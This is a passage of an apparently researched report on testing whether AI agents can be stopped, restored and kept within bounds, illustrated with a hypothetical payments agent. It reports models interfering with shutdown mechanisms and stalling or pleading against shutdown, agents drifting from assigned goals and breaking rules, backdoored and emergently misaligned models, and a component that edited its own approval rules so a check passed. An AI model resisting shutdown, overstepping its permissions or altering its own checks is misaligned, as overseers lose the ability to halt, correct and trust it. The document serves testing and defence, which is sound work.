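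The study does not include runs in which the agent has the correct request from the start. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how many of Opus's failures the interruption caused and how many occurred on tasks Opus would have failed anyway.

An agent can acknowledge an instruction without following it. In one failed run, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh, then changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. A tester who read only the acknowledgement would have wrongly concluded that the agent had followed the instruction.

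Some of the other findings are less reliable. Zou and colleagues report that strong models cope better when the interruption comes later in the task, while weaker models cope worse. Opus's success rate rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. The published figures for the weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are identical on every site at three of the four positions. This looks like a copying error, so it is better to disregard the claim about weaker models for now. Zou and colleagues also found that success rose with the number of interruptions, from 21% with one to 42% with three for Opus. But each interruption supplied information that the agent needed, so the rise doesn't show that agents cope well with frequent interruptions. They discuss DeepSeek's slight fall in success between the second and third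 interruptions as a distinct kind of failure, but it amounts to one task out of 165.

### Shutdown, motive and unclear orders

A shutdown test needs a rule for what counts as resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives one for grading how fine-tuned models respond to messages that announce a shutdown or ask for their views on it. The rule counts pleading, stalling, bargaining, asking for a backup copy and urging the user to object as resistance, but not sentiment, farewells or talk of AI consciousness. A polite attempt to delay still counts, so a payments agent that answered a shutdown notice with "Of course, right after these 12 invoices" would be resisting.

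The rule sensibly separates tone from substance, but it applies only to what a model writes. A model could accept shutdown gracefully while its sub-agents kept making payments, or plead at length against shutdown with no means of preventing it. Scores based only on a model's writing should not go into a failure-to-yield rate.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether models would act to prevent a shutdown. The models worked through simple maths problems on a computer and were warned that it would shut down before they had finished. Several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to. The highest rate of interference for any model and wording was 97% of runs. The rates depended heavily on how clearly the instructions told the model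 to allow the shutdown and on whether they suggested that the model would never run again. Surprisingly, models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to take precedence over a user's messages.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that such interference need not show a motive to keep running. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown came first, the interference disappeared. Palisade's later paper reports that some models interfered even under clear instructions, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the behaviour. A third possible explanation is that training has rewarded models so consistently for finishing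 tasks that they treat any obstacle, including a shutdown, as something to get round.

These explanations make different predictions, and the payments company could test them with four groups of runs. In half of the runs, the instructions state that a stop order overrides the queue of invoices; in the other half, they leave this open. Within each half, some orders shut the agent down and others only cancel the queue. If ambiguity is the cause, a clear statement of priority should end the disobedience. A habit of finishing tasks should make the agent ignore both kinds of order, while a motive to keep running should make it resist shutdown more than cancellation. (Whether capable systems have reasons to develop such a motive is a question for theory, taken up later.)

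The cause of a failure doesn't affect the failure-to-yield rate, since the money leaves either way, but it does affect the repair. If the order was ambiguous, better wording could help, though wording can only be relied on so far. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns, according to the technology news site DIGIT, that agents lack common sense and may interpret instructions in literal or unexpected ways. It recommends that instructions specify when an agent should stop and ask for human approval. But a clerk who has just spotted a run of wrong payments is unlikely to draft a careful order, so the tests should include hurried and badly worded orders.

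### Stops that do not depend on the model

A typed stop order reaches the model as more text, alongside the invoices and its earlier instructions, and the model may not comply. An enforced stop acts outside the model, at the payments program or the bank, so it works regardless of what the model outputs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of the ControlBench configurations guaranteed a stop of this second kind. AutoSkills, for example, inserts written safety instructions into a file that the model reads at the start of a session. Its 0.59 failure rate applies to written instructions and does not indicate how well an enforced stop would work.

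The NCSC wants organisations to have both kinds of stop. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance is to follow. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes cutting the agent's network access and its contact with the infrastructure that runs the model, and that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement on the incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. This is expert advice without measured halting times, but it follows from how the two kinds of stop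 work.

The possible cuts stop different things, so testers should try them one at a time and then together:

- Cutting contact with the model ends new decisions, but the payments program may still be working through commands that the model has already issued.
- Cutting the network keeps those commands from reaching the bank. It also keeps the agent from updating the ledger, if the ledger is on another machine.
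- Revoking the bank credential stops payments and leaves the agent free to email suppliers.

A limit on what an agent may do is harder to enforce than a complete stop. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without settling which actions the agent is authorised to take. If an agent's bank login permits payments of up to €5,000, an instruction to stay below €500 does not prevent it from paying more. To enforce the lower limit, the company needs the bank to apply it to the login, or its own program to check every payment before it is sent.

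An enforced stop may also leave a payment half recorded. A reasonable compromise is to ask the agent to stop, then force it to stop a few seconds later regardless of its response. This gives a cooperative agent time to finish recording the payment, while limiting an uncooperative one to a few extra seconds.

The company should switch off the enforcement while it tests the request. To test the enforcement, it can replace the model with a short script that ignores every message, keeps trying to pay and keeps starting sub-agents. The script cannot recognise that it is in a test, which is a real worry with models. The company can also run it a thousand times for very little money. However, the script tries only the routes its author thought of. A capable model may find others, so the company also needs trials in which people or models search for ways round the stop.

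A person still has to order the system to be stopped. Earlier NCSC guidance tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of the software security firm Checkmarx, quoted by Professional Security, wants that person to be able to stop the agent "without a meeting". A drill should therefore start with the alert and involve whoever is on duty.

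The company could also give the agent less to do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, recommends considering lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. An ordinary program could pay every invoice that exactly matches its purchase order and leave the rest to the agent. If nine invoices in ten match, the agent would make about 4 payments instead of 40 during an hour in which the stop fails.

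## Testing whether a system and its effects can be restored

After the payments agent halts, the company still has three problems to fix. The agent stopped partway through its task, so some invoices are paid, some are half recorded and some are untouched. Money has already left the company's accounts. And if the fault came from the model's training, the model may repeat it as soon as the company restarts the agent. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others, so each needs its own test.

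Tools for restoring a system and its effects are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, covers 435 works, of which only 27 offer any form of rollback. Even fewer can roll back outside effects such as payments.

### Time, loss and share reversed

Computing departments have long set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition that Ohio State University uses for its disaster planning, is roughly the longest that a system's parts can spend in recovery before the organisation suffers. The recovery point objective, in NIST's *RPO* glossary entry, is the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage. Testers run a drill to measure the actual recovery time and data loss, then compare them with the targets. If the company copies its ledger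 every hour on the hour and the disk fails at 14:50, it loses 50 minutes of work, or about 33 entries, which is within a one-hour recovery point objective.

Recovering from a faulty agent is harder than recovering from a failed disk, because the agent keeps writing wrong entries. In the daytime fault described earlier, the company needed 28 minutes to stop the agent and its sub-agents, which made 19 wrong payments. If that fault began at 13:40, the agents would halt at 14:08, and the 14:00 copy of the ledger would already contain wrong entries. The last clean copy would be from 13:00, and restoring it would discard the 40 minutes of good work done before the fault, about 27 entries. Those invoices would then look unpaid, and an agent restarted from the 13:00 ledger would pay them again. The loss therefore depends on how quickly the company detects a fault as well as on how often it copies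 the ledger.

The third measure is the share of effects reversed, which is the number of effects the company has undone divided by the total number the failure caused. This share is worth calculating by value too. If staff get back 18 of the 19 payments, they have reversed 95% of them. But if the missing payment was for €5,000 and the others were for €100 each, they have recovered only 26% of the money.

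### Where to resume

A saved state is not always fit to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. The agent saves version A, which passes the required check, and then an exploratory version B, which fails it. Soon after, a tool call fails. Starting over would repeat the approved work in A, and restoring the latest save would bring back B, so the agent should resume from A if A's approval still applies.

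Zhang and Liu turn this into a procedure:

1. List the saved states that are available after the failure, here A and B.
2. Keep the states that current evidence and the company's rules support. B drops out, and A would too if its approval had expired.
3. For each remaining state, work out which actions the rules permit from there, such as retrying the failed step or making a new plan.
4. Permit one pair of starting point and action, or withhold permission and either halt or call a person.
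5. Check that the agent did what the decision allowed, limit the number of attempts, and keep a record that the recovery itself cannot erase.

In symbols, the permitted pairs are

P = {(b, r) : state b is supported, and action r is permitted from b}

If P is empty, withholding is the only correct result. P can be empty even when a good saved state exists. Suppose the payments agent sends a payment and the bank's reply never arrives. The ledger saved a minute earlier may be correct, but nobody knows whether the money left, and a retry could pay the supplier twice. The agent should halt until a clerk has checked the bank statement. Zhang and Liu count this as correct recovery although no invoice gets paid. They use "recoverability" to mean the quality of the decision, which is narrower than the ability to return to an acceptable state.

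Two sets of challenges tested the choice of starting point. In the 4 scripted challenges, a program saved an approved version of a document or table, then saved a newer version that the rules excluded, and then hit a failure. In the 20 paired challenges, a language model wrote the faulty version B, which left out something the task protected, such as a heading or a citation. Two recovery rules were then applied to the same pair of files, and the model repaired whichever version was restored.

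| Challenges | Recovery rule | Started from the permitted version | Restored it exactly | Final result correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 scripted | Newest saved version | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 scripted | Newest approved version | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 paired | Newest saved version | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 paired | Newest approved version | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The useful finding is that a tester who looked only at the restored bytes or the finished file would have seen no difference between the rules. The zeros are less informative than they look because Zhang and Liu made the newest version the wrong one in every challenge. They also supplied the approval rules, and each of the 20 paired challenges involved one short local file, with checks for exact strings. So the experiments don't show how often real agents resume from a bad state, or whether an agent could judge for itself which state is sound. They also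 don't show that a better starting point gives a better result, since the results here were equally good. I expect the choice of starting point to matter more when the work between restart and repair has effects of its own. For example, an agent that resumes with wrong account numbers in its notes could make several payments before anything corrects the numbers.

Another of their experiments measured how much work is saved by resuming from a checkpoint. When an eight-step task failed at the last step, finishing it took 16 step attempts in total if the system started over and 9 if it resumed from a checkpoint. Both recovery rules saved the same amount of work because the newest version in this test was also the approved one.

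Zhang and Liu tested refusal separately, in 36 runs. The rules required the program to continue in 12 runs and to refuse in 24, either because the evidence had expired or because an outside effect was unresolved. The program decided correctly every time. A program that always refused would have been right in 24 runs, so a test of refusal needs cases in which refusing is wrong. They also replaced one component with a version that widened the permitted actions and then supplied its own altered rules for the final check, which passed. When a trusted program had kept a copy of the rules from before the run, the check correctly failed, but only after the unauthorised action had taken place. The payments company should likewise keep its restart rules somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

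### Which outside effects can be undone

Restoring a system to an earlier state does not undo its effects on the outside world. Rolling back a ledger, for example, does not return money that has already been paid. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as two operations: a return to a checkpoint, and a compensating action for each outside effect since that checkpoint. Some effects have no compensating action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Ticking a box in a form that nobody has submitted is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can cancel it. Completed financial settlements are irreversible.

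Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The payments agent's actions fall into all five classes, if we assume that the bank returns a payment for a fixed fee within 30 minutes and not afterwards:

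| What the agent did | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up a supplier's bank details | No effect | Nothing changed |
| Put a payment in the company's own overnight queue | Restorable | Staff can delete it before it reaches the bank |
| Sent a payment 10 minutes ago | Compensable | The bank returns the money at a known cost |
| Sent a payment two hours ago | Hard to recover | The recipient has to agree to pay it back |
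| Paid a fraudster who has since emptied the account | Irreversible | Nobody is left to ask |
| Emailed one supplier's bank details to another | Irreversible | The recipient has read them |

A payment moves down this table as time passes, so testers have to record when each recovery attempt began. The table also affects how they report the share of effects reversed. Strictly, a recalled payment is compensated rather than restored, because two transfers appear on the bank statement and the company has paid the fee. If staff recall 18 of 19 payments, testers can accurately report that staff restored none, compensated 18 and lost one.

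The order of compensating actions also matters. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in agents to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987, and describes a later agent system that runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Reverse order makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones. The 19 wrong payments don't depend on each other, but each has its own deadline, so staff have to start with the oldest to recall them all. If they started with the newest and worked at the same pace, they would recall only 10.

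Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy somebody else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, then added a later edit by another writer. Restoring the whole copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so it would have passed a simple before-and-after comparison. A restoration test should check that the mistake is gone and that legitimate later work remains.

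Labelling actions as reversible or irreversible is no substitute for testing whether they can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a reversibility label for each of 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The company would learn more by running each undo operation on a copy of its own system.

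### Repairing learned behaviour

Now suppose the staff trace the wrong payments to the model, which its developer had recently fine-tuned on badly labelled invoices. The simplest repair is to restore the weights from before that training. This brings back the old model exactly, but it discards anything useful the model has learned since. It also works only if the developer kept a copy of those weights and knows when the fault began.

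Returning a model to an earlier checkpoint may undo harmful effects of training with little loss of performance. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one example in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 40 steps of such training produced this misalignment, while stopping at step 8 avoided it and kept the model's performance on the coding task. Other models had to stop at 75 to 87% of their progress on the task to avoid it. A developer who saved checkpoints frequently could presumably return to such a point afterwards.

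If no clean copy exists, the developer has to retrain the faulty model, and early results suggested this would be easy. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on secure code after training on insecure code had misaligned it. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps, using about 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. However, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the researchers claim easy repair only for this type of misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a comparable drop from training a misaligned model on the outputs of a well-behaved one. Average misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, even when the training examples were themselves unsafe.

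In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one mid-sized model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and a second round of training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They report that after they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. One model is limited evidence, but matching the lengths is an easy precaution for anyone who wants to attribute a repair to the content of the training examples.

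Retraining can also hide a fault from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When its instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the bad training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate on standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave none on the same test. The payments company should therefore test a repaired model on invoices that resemble the mislabelled ones, as well as on a general sample.

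A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants by training a model to give a certain response only when the input contains a secret trigger. The developer does not know the trigger, so *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests an indirect repair. The developer first trains the model to give a harmless response to a known trigger, which tends to displace the hidden backdoor, and then trains the harmless response out. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the hidden backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest.

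Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cover a wider range of faults. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in data. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to improve a small open model. The score on each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that the training closes:

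closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that behaves properly in 60% of tests before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to perfect behavior, but it still fails one test in five. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Some repairs were only partial. Chen and colleagues report that the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap for sycophancy in two comparisons. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

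These are good results for faults that somebody has already learned to measure. A tendency to pay the wrong accounts has no benchmark until the company or the developer writes one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on other tasks. Developers often train models further, so the company should repeat its repair tests after every update. (How strongly trained behaviour resists later change is a separate question.)

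### Weights that others hold

A developer can repair only the copies of a model that it controls. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can replace the weights on its servers or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them, stored them offline and fine-tuned them. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete other people's copies or make people switch to the corrected version. Publication or theft of the weights therefore breaks Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outsider has received the changed state, and the developer's backups do not help.

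RAND's report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can use and modify open-source models with little oversight, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect. It recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights. However, published weights can help with recovery, because a company with its own copy of a version that worked can always go back to it, while one that rents a model depends on the developer to keep the old version running.

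### When the first stop fails

So far the agent has at least halted. Somani and colleagues consider emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system, with effects that could spread through essential services. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks. Their proposals cover three stages:

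- Detection: governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it, and governments improve the sharing of information, including the tracking of computing resources.
- Escalation: developers write protocols and rehearse them regularly, while governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers.
- Containment: developers prepare measures that are fast and flexible, since firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

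They add that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Containment therefore depends heavily on early detection, which they also describe as underdeveloped.

The payments company can write a small version of such a protocol. If any payment leaves more than five minutes after staff have revoked the agent's credential, the duty manager phones the bank to freeze the account. The freeze also blocks every legitimate payment, including wages, so the company needs a funded second account that the agent has never been able to access.

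The business then has to carry on without the agent. Continuity planners start with a gap analysis, which Cal Poly Pomona's *general acronyms and definitions* describes as a detailed comparison of the business's requirements with its current recovery capabilities. Suppose the agent handles 320 invoices in an eight-hour day, 90 of them are due that day, and a clerk can pay six an hour by hand. Two clerks can pay 96 in the day, which is enough. If one of them is on holiday, 42 invoices are paid late.

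Cal Poly Pomona lists exercises ranging from tabletop discussions to full rehearsals. A discussion might not reveal that the clerks' bank logins have expired, or that the only current list of suppliers is in the agent's notes. Paying invoices by hand for a day would reveal both problems, and would replace the assumed rate of six invoices an hour with a measured one.

The rehearsal also helps set the recovery time objective. The invoices the clerks put off will fall due later in the week, so manual work might cover the company for three days. The developer and the staff would then have three days to find the fault and test a repair. If the clerks could not manage even one day, the managers would feel pressure to restart the agent before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

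## Testing whether behaviour stays within bounds over time

An agent that stops on command and restarts cleanly can still go wrong slowly, over a long run or after its next round of training. To test for this, the payments company picks a measurable behaviour, such as the share of payments that go to a wrong account, and sets a bound on it, say 3%. It then disturbs the agent, which might mean giving it 1,000 invoices in a row, sending it emails that urge it to skip its checks, fine-tuning it on new data, or having a second agent work on the same account. Testers record how far the behaviour departs from normal, how long it takes to get back within the bound, and how many runs never get back.

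Suppose they run 100 copies of each of two agents, A and B, on the test bank. Each copy makes 40 payments an hour, so each figure below is based on 4,000 payments. Both agents normally send 1% of payments to a wrong account. At hour 0, a batch of oddly formatted invoices arrives.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, wrong payments | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.25% |
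| Agent B, wrong payments | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

Agent A's excess over 1% halves every hour, and it is back within the bound after two hours. Agent B hardly reacts at first but worsens by one percentage point every hour. A test that ended after one hour would fail A and pass B. Even over five hours, A has the larger departure, 9% against 7%, so testers need to measure how long each agent takes to return within the bound to see which one is not recovering.

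The averages also hide how errors are spread across copies. B's 7% could mean that every copy gets one payment in 14 wrong, or that seven copies get everything wrong and the other 93 get nothing wrong. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, between a stable group average and persistence within a single run. The distinction matters in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The derailments had no clear link to how full the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, was.

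Recovery times need the same care as halting times. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports a mean recovery time of 4.00 reasoning steps, but only over runs that recovered, so the share of runs that never recovered should be reported with it.

### AI dynamics stability

For the systems they call dynamic, those with an internal memory, Ullrich and colleagues define a property called AI dynamics stability. Let P(t) stand for the probabilities with which the system gives each possible output to each possible input at time t. The change over one step is

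D(t) = KL( P(t) ‖ P(t−1) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The system is stable if

D(t+1) − D(t) ≤ 0

at every step except those at which a new disturbance arrives. After a disturbance, in other words, the system may go on changing, but never faster than it did a step earlier. The model for this is Lyapunov's test from control theory, which looks for an energy-like quantity that never rises as the system runs. The examples come from driving, such as a motion predictor that should settle down after something blocks its view.

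Apply this to the two payments agents, treating each as a system with only two outputs, right account and wrong account:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D for agent A | 0.0115 | 0.0049 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| D for agent B | 0.0022 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |

The values in both rows fall, so both agents pass. Agent B would keep passing until about half its payments were wrong. The definition limits how fast behaviour changes but not how far it is from acceptable behaviour, which Lyapunov's quantity normally measures.

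The condition is also hard to apply to a large language model. The tester has to know the probability of every output for every input at each step, and when disturbances occurred. No one can list all possible invoices and replies, so the tester has to estimate D from a sample. Sampling error alone will sometimes make the estimate rise, and a single rise breaks the condition. If every new invoice counts as a disturbance, the condition applies to hardly any steps. Asking the agent test questions also alters its memory, unless the tester copies its state and questions the copy. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), which sketches its own Lyapunov analysis, concedes that outsiders have no access to the true state or update rule of a deployed system.

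Input-to-state stability is a more forgiving notion from control theory, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) recommends it for control loops that contain a language model. It requires that

distance(t) ≤ β(starting distance, t) + γ(largest disturbance)

where β fades to nothing with time and γ grows with the size of the disturbance. Agent A could satisfy this and agent B could not, if B keeps getting worse. But the guarantee holds only if somebody can put a limit on the model's errors, and for a general-purpose model that is most of the difficulty.

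A practical alternative is to measure distance from a fixed reference. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared small open models, turn by turn, with GPT-4.1 conditioned on the original goal. They then fitted

change in D = a + b × D

where D is now the divergence from the reference. If b is negative, high values tend to come down, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B that level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal. They take the negative slope as evidence of a restoring force. That is weaker than it looks, because pure noise also produces a negative slope (an unusually high reading tends to precede a lower one), and their conversations ran for only 8 to 10 turns. The estimate of where a system settles is still worth having. In this case it settled a long way from the reference.

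### Drift during long tasks

The first systematic goal-drift experiment used models from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made agents portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two aims called for different stocks. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other aim but never ordered it to switch. The drift score compares the agent's investments under this pressure with its investments in a run without it. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned aim without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2.

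When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them to ignore the competing goal reduced drift substantially. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the competing goal as a temporary step and then return to its own. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after 16 such steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so a test that counts only wrong purchases will miss some drift.

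Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment on models from 2025. They scored each step separately, so that an agent could return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. When the record showed GPT-4o mini pursuing a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero. Most of the others could identify the right goal and spent new money on it, but kept the old stocks. A run with a clean start tests whether the agent leaves the bounds but gives little evidence of whether it can return, so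 the payments company should begin some runs with notes and a ledger that already contain mistakes.

Drift can also take a while to appear. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked through 12 tasks under a standing rule while the code contained comments opposing it. GPT-5 mini, told to skip a security check for speed, followed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke that rule. When the rule was to put security first and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini largely kept to it. So some of this drift was towards what many engineers would want anyway, and whether it counts as a failure depends on who set the bound.

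None of this pressure is necessary. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested agents with well-meaning users and no opposing messages. A user might say once that the agent must get approval before deleting email, and then, after a lot of harmless conversation, ask it to go on tidying the inbox. They built 103 scenarios, each in four versions, and ran every version five times. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in the following share of runs:

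| | Rule restated with the task | Rule only in the earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Neither the long history nor leaving the rule unrepeated caused harm on its own. In 11.5% of matched pairs (95% interval 6.4 to 17.1%), the agent finished safely when the rule was restated and unsafely when it was not. A safeguard that restates old rules and checks each action before it runs reduced this rate to zero for GPT-5.5.

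The software around the model can cause the same failure. When a history grows too long, many agent programs replace it with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (2026) finds that the summary can silently drop a rule. A company's own rules, such as "phone every new supplier before the first payment", are more at risk than broad safety norms, which tend to survive. A stability test should therefore run long enough for the program to summarise at least once.

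It is hard to know how long a test needs to be. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tracked accuracy as tasks grew longer and found that a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On such a curve, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step ones. In the other eight combinations, accuracy followed a threshold pattern, where a strong model can look almost perfect up to some critical length and then fail, which a shorter test would not reveal.

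Shen and colleagues add a bound for rule-breaking. If the chance of a violation on each occasion never falls below ε, however well the agent has behaved so far, then

P(at least one violation in n occasions) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, the payments agent has at least a 63% chance of breaking its rule within 1,000 payments, or 25 hours. Over an unlimited run, a violation is certain. But if the chance starts at 0.1% and halves after every payment, the total chance of a violation never exceeds 0.2%. The matched experiment does not plot the violation rate against the length of the run, though testers would learn a good deal from doing so.

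### Further training as a disturbance

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so testers can count how many training examples it takes to push the model's behaviour out of bounds.

The best-known claim about whether behaviour lasts is that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning pulls an aligned model back towards the behaviour it learned in its original training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and divided the effect into resistance and rebound. The models they worked with are now old, and include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma.

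To test for resistance, they saved a model at three stages of fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier stages on later answers (forwards) and later stages on earlier answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss, meaning a better fit, in all 27 comparisons. The losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards in one comparison, but 0.2320 and 0.2327 in another. An earlier stage's answers may be easier to predict, which would produce the same result even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier behaviour.

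The rebound experiment is more troubling. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Their explanation works like two springs in a row, where the softer one stretches more. The shift in how well a model fits each dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

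size of dataset × shift in fit ≈ constant

If the original training data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance moves the aligned behaviour roughly 1,000 times as much as it moves the original behaviour. The derivation assumes a particular data distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. If they are right, such a model is quite stable around the behaviour it had before alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, links the return to that behaviour mostly to examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would predict. Testers should include such examples in the data they use to disturb the model.

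Newer work tests whether earlier training can make good behaviour last. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) instead favoured profit over the charter. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so interviewing the model about the rules would not have revealed the problem.

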